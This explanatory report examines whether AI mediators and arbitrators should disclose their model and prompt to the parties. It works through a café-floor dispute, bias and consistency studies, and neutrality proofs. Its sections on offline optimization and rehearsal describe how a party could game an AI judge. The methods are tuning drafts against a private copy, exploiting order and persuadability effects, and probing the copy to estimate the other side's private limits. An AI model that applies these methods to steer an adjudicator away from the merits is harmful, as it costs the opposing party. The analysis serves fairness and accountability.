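# Should an AI Mediator's Model and Prompt Be Disclosed to the Disputants?

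## What is an AI mediator's configuration, and how much of it do parties see?

An AI mediator is software that takes the parties' submissions in a dispute and proposes or drafts a resolution. If the outcome binds the parties, the system is an AI arbitrator. The systems now in use rely on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from large bodies of text and use them to generate new text. Online dispute resolution is older than these models. In LawSites' *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026), the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi recalls becoming a mediator in 1999 for SquareTrade, eBay's original dispute forum. A party could ask who a human mediator was but could not privately rehearse a case on him. A party can do this with an AI mediator if they know which model the operator uses and what instructions it runs on. This report is about whether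 operators should disclose that information.

In an invented dispute, a contractor quoted a café owner $12,000 to tile her dining room, and she paid in full. He then invoiced her another $6,000 for levelling the concrete underneath, which the quote had not mentioned. She says she never agreed to it. He points to a text she sent while the old floor was up: "do whatever it needs." Four of the new tiles have since cracked. He has several disputed invoices every year, and this is her first.

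Suppose they take the dispute to Adri, an AI mediator that the New Hampshire company Dyspute.ai relaunched in January 2026. It costs $299 per mediation, and the company considers it best for two-party disputes under $25,000. Each party first has a private chat in which Adri asks what happened, which dates and documents matter, and what a resolution would look like. Adri summarizes each chat, each party corrects their own summary, and the parties then exchange summaries. Adri uses both chats to generate a first proposal, for example that she pays $3,500 and he replaces the cracked tiles. Both vote on it. Each sees how the other voted, but according to LawSites, only Adri and any human mediator supervising the case see the reasons they give. She can therefore tell Adri that she would pay $4,000 if he made the repair before the summer, and he will not see that. Up to 15 proposals can follow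 over seven days, or the two can make each other direct offers. If they agree, the platform drafts a settlement.

The submissions only partly explain why the figure is $3,500 rather than $2,000 or $5,000. The rest comes from the configuration, which is everything that fixes how the system behaves before either party types anything.

### The parts of a configuration

The first part of an AI mediator's configuration is the language model, including its exact version. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, three people from Kleros, a platform that settles disputes with crowdsourced jurors, describe running 99 customer complaints against a cryptocurrency exchange through two models with the same instruction files and decision rules. ChatGPT 5.5 found for the customer in three cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14. The sample is small and comes from one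 company, and Kleros has a commercial interest in how people settle disputes, but the instructions cannot explain the gap because they were identical. An operator can also train a model further on its own examples, creating a private variant that nobody else can rent, so a model's public name does not always identify it.

The next part of the configuration is the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any submission. Without them, a model may not mediate at all. Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* reports that a user who simply asks a model to act as judge or mediator will generally get a defensive reply and a suggestion to consult a lawyer. The instructions also give the model a role and limits. Renee Jackson, who founded Dyspute.ai, describes several of Adri's limits in MedAItion's *Meet Adri*, a column in the American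 Arbitration Association's mediation magazine. Adri must work only from the case file, must ignore demographic information and does no legal analysis. The last limit matters to the contractor because whether a text message can amend a written quote is a legal question, and a mediator that looks only for common ground may never address it.

Scoring criteria may be in the prompt or in a separate check. Jackson and her co-founder wrote rubrics that the platform uses to score every proposal for quality. A rubric that rewards meeting in the middle would push proposals in the floor dispute towards $3,000 whatever the text message meant, while one that rewards fidelity to the written quote would push them towards zero.

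Sampling settings control how random the model's output is. At each step the model gives every possible next fragment *i* a score *z*, and the software picks fragment *i* with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. When *T* is close to zero, the software nearly always picks the top-scoring fragment, so the same file yields much the same proposal each time. At higher values, the café owner might see $3,200 on one run and $4,100 on the next. A single surprising proposal is therefore weak evidence of bias, and testing for bias takes many runs.

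Document processing is an easily overlooked part of the configuration. Software has to convert photographs and scans into a form the model can use, and it often selects which passages the model receives. The makers of an "AI judge" called Arbitrus explain in Law360's *Founders Of 'AI Judge' Arbitrus On Arbitration Tech's Promise* that their system finds case law by cosine similarity, which represents each text as a long list of numbers and ranks texts by how nearly their lists point in the same direction. If a precedent ranks too low, the model never receives it, however the prompt is worded.

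The last part of a configuration is any further steps, such as Arbitrus's use of several models to cross-check the sources it retrieves. Many products chain several model calls and end with a person's approval. That person is the only component a party could not reproduce in a private copy, whatever was disclosed.

### The AAA's AI Arbitrator, step by step

The café owner can refuse anything Adri suggests, because a mediator has no power to impose terms. A mediator is a neutral who helps the parties reach their own agreement and may talk to each of them in confidence. In arbitration, the parties agree in advance to accept the arbitrator's decision, and a court will enforce it. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body, has run an AI Arbitrator since November 2025, which it built with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm.

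If the contractor had gone there, he would have filed online with a short account of the claim, the sum he wants and the arbitration agreement. He would also have paid $2,500, a steep fee for a $6,000 claim. The owner has ten business days to agree to the AI process. If she declines and their contract already names the AAA, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. If she accepts, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set three rounds of filings: his submission, hers, and his reply, with ten business days for each. A counterclaim for the cracked tiles would cost her another $2,500 and add a fourth round. There is no hearing, and neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything outside the filings.

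The software then summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and each side confirms or corrects the summary. In the American Arbitration Association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's chief executive, phrased the question to the parties as "Did I get it right?" She regards this step as a benefit in itself, because people accept a loss more readily when they believe someone understood their case. The parties then receive a fuller case summary with key issues and a timeline, and may comment on it. Their comments go to a human arbitrator whom the system selects from the AAA's roster. Either party may object to the arbitrator.

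After that, the parties see nothing until the end. The AI summarizes the key issues, and the arbitrator edits the summaries. The AI then analyzes each issue, on which the arbitrator can give feedback, and drafts an award. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs it. According to the American Arbitration Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, parties see only the award the arbitrator issues, not the issue analyses or the draft. The café owner could not tell whether a figure of $4,500 came from the software or the arbitrator.

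Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the human arbitrator changes the AI's draft. On its product page, the AAA stresses that a human always decides the outcome, while under the rules both parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision" that the human reviews, revises as needed and finalises. The award is due five business days after the comment stage closes, which leaves little time for both drafting and review. In the system's first months, Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* noted that the AAA had published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator reviews the submissions or the draft.

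In July 2026, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained* still listed only two-party, documents-only construction cases as eligible, with expansion planned. It excluded complex or multi-party matters, large-dollar claims and cases that need witness testimony. The café floor dispute would be eligible. The rules are already broader than the product, covering any two-party dispute on the platform, and they let parties choose a non-binding award at the outset.

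The accounts agree on what the system was trained on but are vague about how. Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the system learned from more than 1,500 construction awards and that the AAA then fine-tuned it with expert-labelled examples. Strictly, fine-tuning means changing the model's internal numbers, but product descriptions often use "trained" more loosely, to mean that examples and guidance were placed in the prompt. A leaked or published prompt would nearly reproduce the system if the awards shaped only the prompt, but not if they shaped the model itself.

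### Degrees of disclosure

An operator can open a configuration to the parties by degrees:

1. That an AI system takes part, and at which steps.
2. The model and its version, which let a party look up tests of that model or rent it.
3. The criteria. The café owner would learn, for instance, whether the system ranks a signed quote above a text message.
4. The full system prompt, word for word.
5. A runnable copy, with the same model, prompt, settings, document processing and further steps, which the party can use in private as often as it likes.

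How closely others can reproduce a mediator from its published prompt and model name depends on how it is built. If it consists of one prompt on a model that anyone can rent, they can run a copy with perhaps an afternoon's work. If it consists of a privately trained model and a dozen linked steps, the prompt lets them build only an approximation.

The AAA gives a detailed account of the first degree, but its product page, rules, launch release and explanatory articles name no model or version and reproduce no prompt or scoring criteria. The product page also lists a technical overview and release notes among its resources. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), in a passage that the digest site Briefly carries, reports that the AAA built the system on OpenAI's models. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) relays the AAA's statement that it uses structured legal prompt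 libraries, which reveals little beyond the fact that the prompts exist.

The configuration also changes over time. The product page lists notes for a Release 1.6. Under the rules, the version in force on the day of filing governs the case, but no similar provision covers the software, so the model that drafts the café award may differ from the one running when the contractor filed.

The AAA withholds the text of the configuration but offers a Resolution Simulator, which it says applies the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator to one party's submissions (American Arbitration Association, 2026). A party can thus get something close to the fifth degree of disclosure without the second, third or fourth.

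Dyspute.ai tells parties which of their messages the other side will see and which stay private. In interviews, Jackson has been fairly open about what Adri's instructions cover, including the ethical standards of the American Bar Association and of JAMS, a large private provider of arbitration and mediation. She has also said that Adri runs on two language models, down from three. Neither LawSites nor MedAItion names the models or prints the instructions or the rubrics. Users have only the founder's statement that Adri ignores demographic information. There is also little track record to check. The company now sells mainly to mediation providers, whose pilots are only beginning to generate case data. An earlier classroom exercise compared seven student groups using a human mediator with seven using an AI one. Jackson reports that many of the students preferred the AI, but their preference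 doesn't show whether its proposals were fair.

Some practitioners want parties to have a right to more than this, though neither of the following proposals covers the prompt. The Kleros team wants the model and version entered in the procedural record, as an arbitrator's identity is. Omer Er, a New York lawyer quoted in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, calls for non-waivable disclosure of the extent of the AI's involvement and the dataset behind it.

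### Offline optimization and gaming

Offline optimization means privately testing and revising a submission against a copy or imitation of the mediator before filing it. The contractor would write his statement, run it through the copy about twenty times and note the average award. He would then change a paragraph and test it again, keeping any change that raised the average. He needs only the copy, time and a guess at what the other side will file.

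Under the AAA's rules, the claimant does not always have to guess what the owner will submit. When there is no counterclaim, his reply is the last filing, and by then he has everything she has submitted. He could spend ten business days tuning the reply against the complete record, and she could respond only by commenting on the AI's summary. With Adri, the order of filing gives no such advantage, because each intake chat is private and he would have to invent her side.

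Gaming, more narrowly, means changing a submission so that it wins an outcome the merits do not warrant. The law firm Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) advises parties to organise submissions "with AI readability in mind", using clear headings, exhibits in logical order and short position statements. Nobody should object to that. If the contractor adds dated photographs of the uneven concrete and the award rises by $1,000, the award rests on better evidence. If it rises by $1,000 because he found that the copy awards more whenever he files the text message under the heading "Undisputed facts", he has gamed the system. Rehearsal can turn up both kinds of change, and the contractor may not care which is which. Where the merits are unclear, as they are here, an outsider would struggle to tell them apart.

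In arbitration, a gamed award directly costs the loser money, which a court will help to collect. Under the AAA's rules, the arbitrator can afterwards correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The safeguards apply before the award is issued, when the opponent sees the filings and can usually answer them, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft.

In mediation the café owner can reject a gamed proposal, so it takes nothing from her by itself. But Adri makes its first proposal before either side has made an offer, so that proposal sets the starting point for everything afterwards. A trick in the other party's private chat may also go unanswered, because she sees only the resulting summary. A copy of the mediator might also threaten the confidences that mediation depends on. A party who knows his own input and the resulting proposal could try many versions of the other side's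 private answers until the copy produced the same figure, and so estimate how far she would go. This is an inference from how such systems work, not a reported incident. But even suspecting it would give her a reason to tell the mediator less.

The café owner has a good reason to want the whole configuration. If the system favours contractors, she cannot tell from one proposal, but with a copy she could swap the parties' roles, run the file a hundred times and compare the results. Any copy complete enough for that check would also let the contractor practise his arguments on it, and he would probably get more use out of it because he could spread the effort over several invoices a year. If the operator discloses nothing, the contractor cannot practise on the exact system, though he still learns a little from every case he brings, and the café owner has to take the operator's word that the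 system is neutral.

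## What can disputants check once they have the model and the prompt?

Suppose the operator tells the café owner which model and version it uses, shows her the full prompt and gives her a copy she can run herself. She wants to know whether the mediator will treat her fairly, and she can make four separate checks, which need different amounts of disclosure.

| Check | Least disclosure it needs | What else it takes |
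|---|---|---|
| Read the prompt for slanted or manipulative instructions | The full system prompt | An hour and some care |
| Swap the parties' names and roles to see whether the outcome changes | A way to run the system, even without reading its prompt | Many repeated runs |
| Measure which side the system favours over many past cases | A way to run the system; the model's name and version allow a rough version | A stock of past cases |
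| Confirm that the disclosed system is the one that ran | Even a runnable copy is not enough | Evidence from the operator about the actual run |

### Reading the prompt

Reading the prompt is the easiest check, and it can reveal bad instructions that other checks would miss. The prompt might tell the mediator to open with a figure close to the sum claimed, or to press harder on whichever party seems more ready to settle. The owner would spot either instruction within minutes. She would struggle to find the second any other way, because the mediator would follow it in private chats. A published list of criteria would not help her much, since the operator could leave such an instruction out.

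Disputants can also check what the prompt omits. If it doesn't specify who must prove that a disputant approved extra work, the model's training will determine how it handles that question.

The prompt shows what the operator asked for, which may differ from what the model does. Disputants could confirm from Adri's printed prompt that it includes the instruction to ignore demographic information, but not that the model follows it. Models also apply the same rule differently. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models as judges of Korean customer-support conversations. In 36 cases, the customer's situation fell under an exception, but the customer described it only indirectly. The share of verdicts that followed the rule's literal wording ranged from 43% to 92% across the models. If the café mediator's prompt required "written approval" for extra work, one model might accept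 any text message as approval while another might consider what the owner meant by it. The owner could not tell from the prompt alone which way her mediator would apply the rule.

When an operator has privately trained the model on past awards, any slant in those awards is in the model's weights, so disputants can't find it by reading the prompt either.

### Swapping the parties

For the swap check, the owner changes only one detail in the file, one that should not matter, and compares the results. She might put a man's name on her statement or exchange the two parties' surnames. She only needs to be able to run the system. The AAA's Resolution Simulator would allow part of this check without revealing the prompt, if it matches the AI Arbitrator as closely as the AAA says. However, it takes only one side's submissions.

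Roles are harder to swap than names, because a fair mediator may have good reason to treat a claimant and a respondent differently. For example, the person asking for money usually has to prove the claim. It would be more useful for her to rewrite the file so that she has already paid the extra $6,000 and wants it back, then check how far the result moves and whether the law on burden of proof would justify the change. She should also reverse the order of the two statements. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of answers on 29 tasks, 50 times each. GPT-4o-mini preferred whichever answer came first on 21 of the 29.

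If disputants swap a name in the case and the mediator's outcome changes, that single change is weak evidence of bias. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) gave 11 models short decision scenarios from ten fields, including hiring, lending and the assessment of legal cases. Changing names or other demographic details altered 2.2% of decisions, changing the prestige of a source altered 5.8%, and rephrasing the same facts altered 5.0%. But changing only punctuation or a single synonym also altered about 5%, so on average the demographic changes had no more effect than these trivial edits. Some effects were much larger in particular fields. For example, changing the prestige of a source altered 22.6% of investment recommendations.

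Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) found much more bias. In *LLMs on Trial*, they had 16 models sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases, using 177,100 versions of the facts that varied 65 attributes. They report pervasive bias, most pronounced for demographic attributes. The findings may differ partly because each team measured something different. A prison term in months shows small shifts that a yes-or-no decision hides. The floor dispute ends in a dollar figure, so the owner would learn more by comparing average awards than by counting wins. Hu and colleagues also varied details that few parties would think to test, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online.

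A disputant who sees only wins and losses needs many runs to detect the effect of a swap. If she wins half the time with the unchanged file, then by the standard formula for comparing two proportions, about 100 runs of each version would usually reveal a swap that raised her win rate to 70%. Detecting a rise to 60% would take nearly 400 runs of each.

### Running the same file twice

The results of all these tests are noisy, considerably so on hard legal questions. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They used a model to condense each appeal into five paragraphs, with the names changed and each side's best arguments stated at equal strength. They then asked three leading models which party should win, 20 times per question, with the temperature at zero. They called a model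 unstable on a question if any of its 20 answers differed.

Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, whose temperature users cannot lower, was unstable on 14 of 50 questions. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in how the arguments were weighed. Different models tended to be unstable on different questions, and the correlations between their stability scores were all below 0.2. Testing a different model therefore gives disputants little evidence about which cases the mediator's model would answer inconsistently.

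Those models are now old, and split appeals are about as hard as legal questions get. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes a later study that ran each of a set of legal tasks 1,000 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The models were 97–100% consistent on multiple-choice questions of legal knowledge, but on complex tasks even the best, Sonnet 4, was only 57% consistent. Answers counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the conclusion matched, so the winner would have changed less often than that figure suggests.

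Some 2026 models are more consistent on other kinds of judgment. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify 774 reports by AI agents, eight times each. All eight classifications agreed for 91.1% of the reports, and a single classification matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Classifying a report is probably easier than deciding a split appeal, so some of the improvement may come from the easier task.

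Noise is also concentrated in close cases. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four models as judges on general writing and reasoning benchmarks, ten times each, with the version fixed and the temperature at zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 5% overall but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. Gemini's overall ranking of the competing systems still changed little between runs, so a party can trust an average over many cases far more than any single verdict.

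Human arbitrators are no more consistent as a group. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study of how to fill gaps in contracts, reports that people disagree with one another much more than models do. It argues in favor of models because their uncertainty can be measured, so lawyers can decide when to distrust them. The café owner can run a copy of the mediator a hundred times and learn that her case is close to a coin toss, which she can't do with a retired judge. An operator could also reduce the noise by running each case several times and taking the majority result. In Yagubyan's test, the majority of 11 runs matched the majority of 50 about 95% of the time, though his tasks were not legal ones.

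### Measuring the lean over past cases

A mediator can pass a name-swap test and still favour businesses over customers in general. To find out, the parties need to run a set of past disputes through the system and count how often it favours each side. The Kleros comparison of ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in Wolters Kluwer did this with 99 complaints against Lemon, a Latin American exchange, about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. It used the same instructions that Kleros had given its human jurors.

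Opus 4.7 ruled for the consumer in 14 cases and ChatGPT in three, which put Opus 4.7 closer to the human jurors' results. The team then ran the same cases through the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, which agreed with Opus 4.7 on 88 and differed on 11. Ten of those 11 rulings changed from the consumer to the platform and one changed the other way, so the platform's win rate rose from 86% to 95%.

Opus 4.8 showed a pattern of requiring claimants to prove their case from the documents they had filed and reading ambiguous contract terms in the platform's favour. In one dispute, a customer challenged a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no authentication evidence linking the payment to him. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong initial case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer still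 had to prove his claim.

Federico Ast runs Kleros, William George directs its research and Robert Dean sits on its supervisory board, so they have an interest in the results of their study. They compared the models with Kleros's own jurors, and they recommend deciding cases with large panels of models, which resembles the company's existing service. They do link to the data. The sample is small, and they report no repeat runs of the same model, which would have shown how many of the changes were noise.

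Noise is still an unlikely explanation for the result, and the two versions very probably lean differently. An unchanged model run twice would flip cases in both directions about equally often, so a split as lopsided as ten to one would occur by chance only about once in 85 attempts. If Opus were as noisy on these disputes as Opus 4.8 was on the agent reports, two runs of one version would disagree on at most four or five of the 99 cases, but Kleros found 11 disagreements.

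The study doesn't show whether the newer version is less fair, because it has no independent record of who deserved to win. A 95% win rate for the platform could mean that most of the complaints were weak. But the count does show that a change of version can move outcomes towards one side while the instructions stay the same, which a party who had read only the prompt would have missed.

The rule on burden of proof would help the café owner because the contractor is claiming money from her. If she had paid the extra $6,000 and then asked for it back, the same rule would work against her. An operator who notices that the mediator favors one side in this way can correct it, for instance by stating in the prompt who has to prove what.

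A disputant cannot easily tally outcomes herself, because mediation and arbitration files are usually private and the operator and the repeat players hold most of them. Her best option is to look up someone else's test of the same model, so even the model's name and version are useful to her, though a test under different instructions is only a rough guide. The same information also helps the other side because, according to the Kleros paper, a company that knows a particular version tends to favour it has every reason to name that version in its dispute clause.

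### Confirming which system ran

Even with a flawless copy, the owner cannot confirm that the same system handled her case. She could not check at all with the AAA, because she never sees its software's draft. Adri shows its proposals, so she could compare hers with the copy's. If she received $2,000 and the copy never proposed less than $3,000 in 100 runs, she would have grounds for a complaint. If the copy's proposals ranged from $1,500 to $5,000, she would learn nothing from the comparison.

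This is harder when the operator rents a model that runs on a provider's shared servers, as many do. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, sent such models byte-for-byte identical requests on different days. The two sets of answers had an agreement score of 0.78, below the 0.99 they had required, although the recorded metadata were in order. Replays on the same day agreed hardly any better, so the cause was probably the shared servers rather than a silent update. Either way, a mismatch does not prove to the café owner that the operator switched systems. The model may also be unavailable by the time a party challenges an award a year later. Ayyagari had planned to compare two generations of Gemini, but the host withdrew the older one during the study.

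Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposes locking in the AI system in advance in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and someone has to decide whether it did. Hall describes a market of more than $6 million on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, where the government declared one winner and international observers alleged fraud. Some platforms settle such disputes by a vote among holders of a digital token, who may have bet on the result themselves.

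Hall proposes that the creator of a contract name the exact model version, prompt and permitted information sources, and commit them to a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter. Traders can read these terms before deciding whether to put in money. After the event, the model runs with the committed prompt and its answer decides who gets paid. Nobody can bribe the model or change the rules midway. The model will make mistakes, but Hall thinks predictability matters more than perfection, because traders who know the model's tendencies can allow for them in the price. He concedes that someone could plant stories in the news sources the model reads, or try to corrupt its training data long in advance. Hall works with the research lab of a16z, a venture firm that invests in crypto companies, and advises blockchain projects.

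His argument about price does not apply well to the dispute over the café floor. A trader can take either side of a contract, so a known lean hurts nobody in particular once the price reflects it. The contractor is on the same side in all his disputes, so a lean towards contractors benefits him each time. The owner could allow for it only by agreeing to a different price when she signed the quote, before she knew there would be a dispute.

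Committing to a model also doesn't guarantee that it will give the same answer twice. In Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*, David Christopher objects that the losing side could rerun the committed model on the same prompt and get the opposite answer. He points to the company EigenAI, which says it got identical outputs in all of 10,000 test runs by standardising the hardware and replacing the usual mathematical software. Zhu and Zhang ran models on their own server with software meant to prevent such variation, but it worked only while the server was lightly used. Under heavy use, disagreement rose 8.4-fold, back to the level of a shared service. A blockchain record would prove which configuration the operator promised, but disputants would need separate evidence that the operator used it.

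### Neutrality when the parties write the input

Gensyn, a company that is designing an AI system to settle prediction markets, has turned Hall's idea of a neutral judge into mathematics. In Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, *Y* is the true answer to a question and *Ŷ* is the answer the system reports. *W* is the state of the outside world, such as the weather and the news. *θ* records who holds which bet and how much money is at stake. The system is credibly neutral if, for every possible *θ*,

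Pr(*Ŷ* | *Y*, *W*, *θ*) = Pr(*Ŷ* | *Y*, *W*).

A judge is neutral if, once the truth and the state of the world are fixed, changing who has money on what does not change the chance of any answer. A neutral judge can still be inaccurate. Gensyn's example is a potato, which no bet can influence but which has no information about the weather.

The definition matters because, in Gensyn's design, token holders can overturn the AI's first answer if a share *α* of the votes goes against it. An attacker who wants a false result needs a share *α* to overturn a correct answer, but only about 1 − *α* to block the correction of a wrong one. Gensyn measures the system's vulnerability as the larger of (1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*) and *εα*, where *ε* is the chance that the AI is wrong.

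If people with money at stake can influence the AI's first answer, the designer has to plan for any error rate *ε* from 0 to 1. The worst-case vulnerability is then the larger of *α*, the share of votes needed to overturn the answer, and 1 − *α*. This is never below one half, so the best rule is a simple majority. If the first answer is credibly neutral, *ε* stays fixed and the best threshold is 1 − *ε*, which reduces the vulnerability to *ε*(1 − *ε*). For an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, overturning its answer should take 95% of the votes, and the vulnerability is 4.75%.

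Gensyn argues that an operator can approximate neutrality by fixing the model's weights and prompt before a prediction market opens. This is plausible for a question such as whether it rained on a given day, because people betting on the answer do not normally write the weather reports. The argument is weaker for a dispute, because the disputants write nearly everything the system reads.

The café example shows how the definition then fails. With $6,000 at stake, the contractor types his statement in an evening, but with $60,000 at stake, he hires a lawyer or tests many drafts on a copy of the mediator. The quote, the text message, the concrete and the cracked tiles are the same in both versions, and so are the truth and the state of the world. But the mediator reads a different statement and may propose a different share of the claim. *Ŷ* now depends on *θ* through the filings, even though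 nobody has changed the model or the prompt.

The system would meet the definition if the filings counted as part of *W*, because it treats identical filings identically whoever has money at stake. But this is a much weaker property, since it rules out bribing the mediator but lets the parties spend whatever they like on the filings it reads. Gensyn's analysis does not cover that case, leaving the manipulation of data sources to future work. It does list as a known weakness that models tend to side with whichever framing sounds more confident.

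Some features of a dispute help restore neutrality. The other side can answer a misleading statement, and a signed quote or a dated photograph is harder to reshape than an argument. If both parties prepare equally well, their efforts may partly cancel out. The floor dispute is lopsided, though, because only the contractor has other disputes in which to reuse the preparation.

Gensyn's result is also relevant, by analogy, to the AAA's human arbitrator, whose role is roughly like the token holders'. The arbitrator has to decide how wrong the AI's draft must look before changing it. Heavy deference makes sense if the draft is usually right and neither party could steer it. But if the contractor's preparation shaped the draft, deferring to it carries his advantage into the award, and the arbitrator has no direct way to tell whether it did.

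## What does a party gain by rehearsing against the exact system?

With a private copy of the mediator, the contractor can write several versions of his statement, score each one, keep the best, and write variations on it. He doesn't need to know why one version scores higher. A language model can do the writing, so a hundred versions take him little more effort than ten.

How much a party gains by rehearsing depends on how many versions of its case it tries, how much the mediator's response varies between versions that deserve the same result, and how well its practice scores predict the mediator's.

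### Picking the best of many drafts

Suppose the mediator in effect scores the strength of a party's claim on a ten-point scale. The party writes *n* drafts that rest on the same facts and have equal merit, so an ideal mediator would score them all alike. A real mediator's scores will vary around an average with a standard deviation of *σ*, roughly how far a typical draft's score falls from that average. The scores the drafts get in rehearsal will vary too. The correlation *r* between the two sets of scores is 1 if the rehearsal scores predict the mediator's perfectly and 0 if they don't help predict them.

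He files the draft with the highest practice score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of *n* drafts will on average lie *e*(*n*) standard deviations above the practice mean, where *e*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. That is about 1.54 for 10 drafts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Only a fraction *r* of this lead survives when the mediator reads the same draft, because the rest came from luck or from quirks that the mediator doesn't share. So

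expected gain = *r* × *σ* × *e*(*n*).

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any mediator. Suppose *σ* is 0.5 points and he tests 100 drafts. For an exact copy, take *r* = 0.9, a little below 1 because even the same system gives somewhat different answers from run to run. The gain is 0.9 × 0.5 × 2.51, or about 1.13 points. For a surrogate, a different model used as a stand-in, take *r* = 0.5, which gives a gain of about 0.63 points. He could get that much without disclosure, so disclosure adds the other half a point. If the award moved in proportion to the score, half a point on the $6,000 claim would be worth about $300, and the whole gain from the exact copy about $680. That may not be worth an evening's work on one invoice, but on a $60,000 claim the sums would be ten times larger.

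Each extra draft helps less than the one before. On the exact copy, 10 drafts gain him 0.69 points and 1,000 gain him 1.46. He would need nearly 200,000 drafts on the surrogate to match 100 on the copy, so a better practice system helps him far more than extra drafts on a poor one. But the copy's advantage depends heavily on how good the surrogate is. If the surrogate's correlation were 0.8 instead of 0.5, disclosure would add only about 0.13 points.

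The same gain can matter more when a legal question has a yes-or-no answer, as many do. If a claim succeeds only when it scores above 5, and his drafts average 4, a draft picked at random would win about 2% of the time. The best of 100 on the surrogate would win about 20% of the time, and the best of 100 on the exact copy about two thirds of the time. If his drafts averaged exactly 5, the surrogate alone would raise his chance of winning from 50% to about 90%, so the copy could add little. Under these assumptions, disclosure helps most with claims that fall somewhat short of the threshold, which are also the claims where a gamed result does the most harm.

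Some of these assumptions overstate the gain from rehearsing, and others understate it. Drafts from one language model tend to resemble each other, so 100 of them may help him no more than a much smaller number of independent drafts. The calculation also assumes that he knows what the café owner will file. If he has to invent her side, even an exact copy will predict the mediator less well. On the other hand, the formula covers only one round of picking, and a party who keeps revising the best draft could gain more. He could also run each draft many times and average the scores. If run-to-run noise is the only thing keeping *r* at 0.9, averaging could raise it to about 0.95 but no higher, because the mediator's actual run would still be noisy.

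### How far model judges follow the better advocate

If good advocacy doesn't move the mediator, *σ* is close to zero and this arithmetic doesn't matter. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much advocacy moves models that act as judges. They chose 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, reasoning that a dissent marks a question on which competent lawyers disagree.

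They had four models write 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words for each side. A judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side, always by different advocates, and then named a winner. They ran about 24,000 trials across 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning allowed.

Their measure of persuadability ignores who ought to have won, which nobody can say for such cases, and looks only at which advocate did. If two advocates meet *n* times before the same judge and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ times, the judge's pairwise persuadability is

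*p*₂ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

Each advocate argued a randomly chosen side, so the merits should even out. A judge unaffected by advocacy would give each advocate half the wins and score 0, while a judge that always sided with the same advocate would score 0.5. Population persuadability is the average score over all six pairings of advocates.

Every judge was persuadable. Population persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, which means the better advocate in an average pairing won between 58% and 70% of the time. The strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, beat the weakest, GPT-4o, between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The low end of the persuadability range slightly overstates the effect, because each pair met only about 100 times and the measure takes absolute differences, so even a judge deciding at random would score about 0.04.

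| Judge model | Better advocate wins, average pairing | Strongest beats weakest | Verdict changes when the two sides swap places | Verdict changes after an argument for the losing side only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
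| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The first two columns of figures come from trials in which the advocates saw only the facts and the legal question. GPT-5 nano's verdict changed in more than half the trials when the two sides swapped places, and a one-sided argument changed it 82% of the time, although the model at first looks like the most independent judge. Suttle and Lillis conclude that such small models probably can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. The larger commercial models resisted one-sided arguments, which suggests that they had formed a view of the case.

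Changing the order of the two sides changed 11% to 18% of verdicts even for the large commercial models, and 16% to 26% for the large models that anyone can download. A practice copy that presents the parties in a different order from the real mediator will therefore predict the mediator less well. When asked the same question repeatedly without any arguments, the large commercial models gave their usual answer 89% to 97% of the time. That makes a correlation of 0.9 between two runs of the same system plausible, though agreement between verdicts is not the same measure as correlation between scores.

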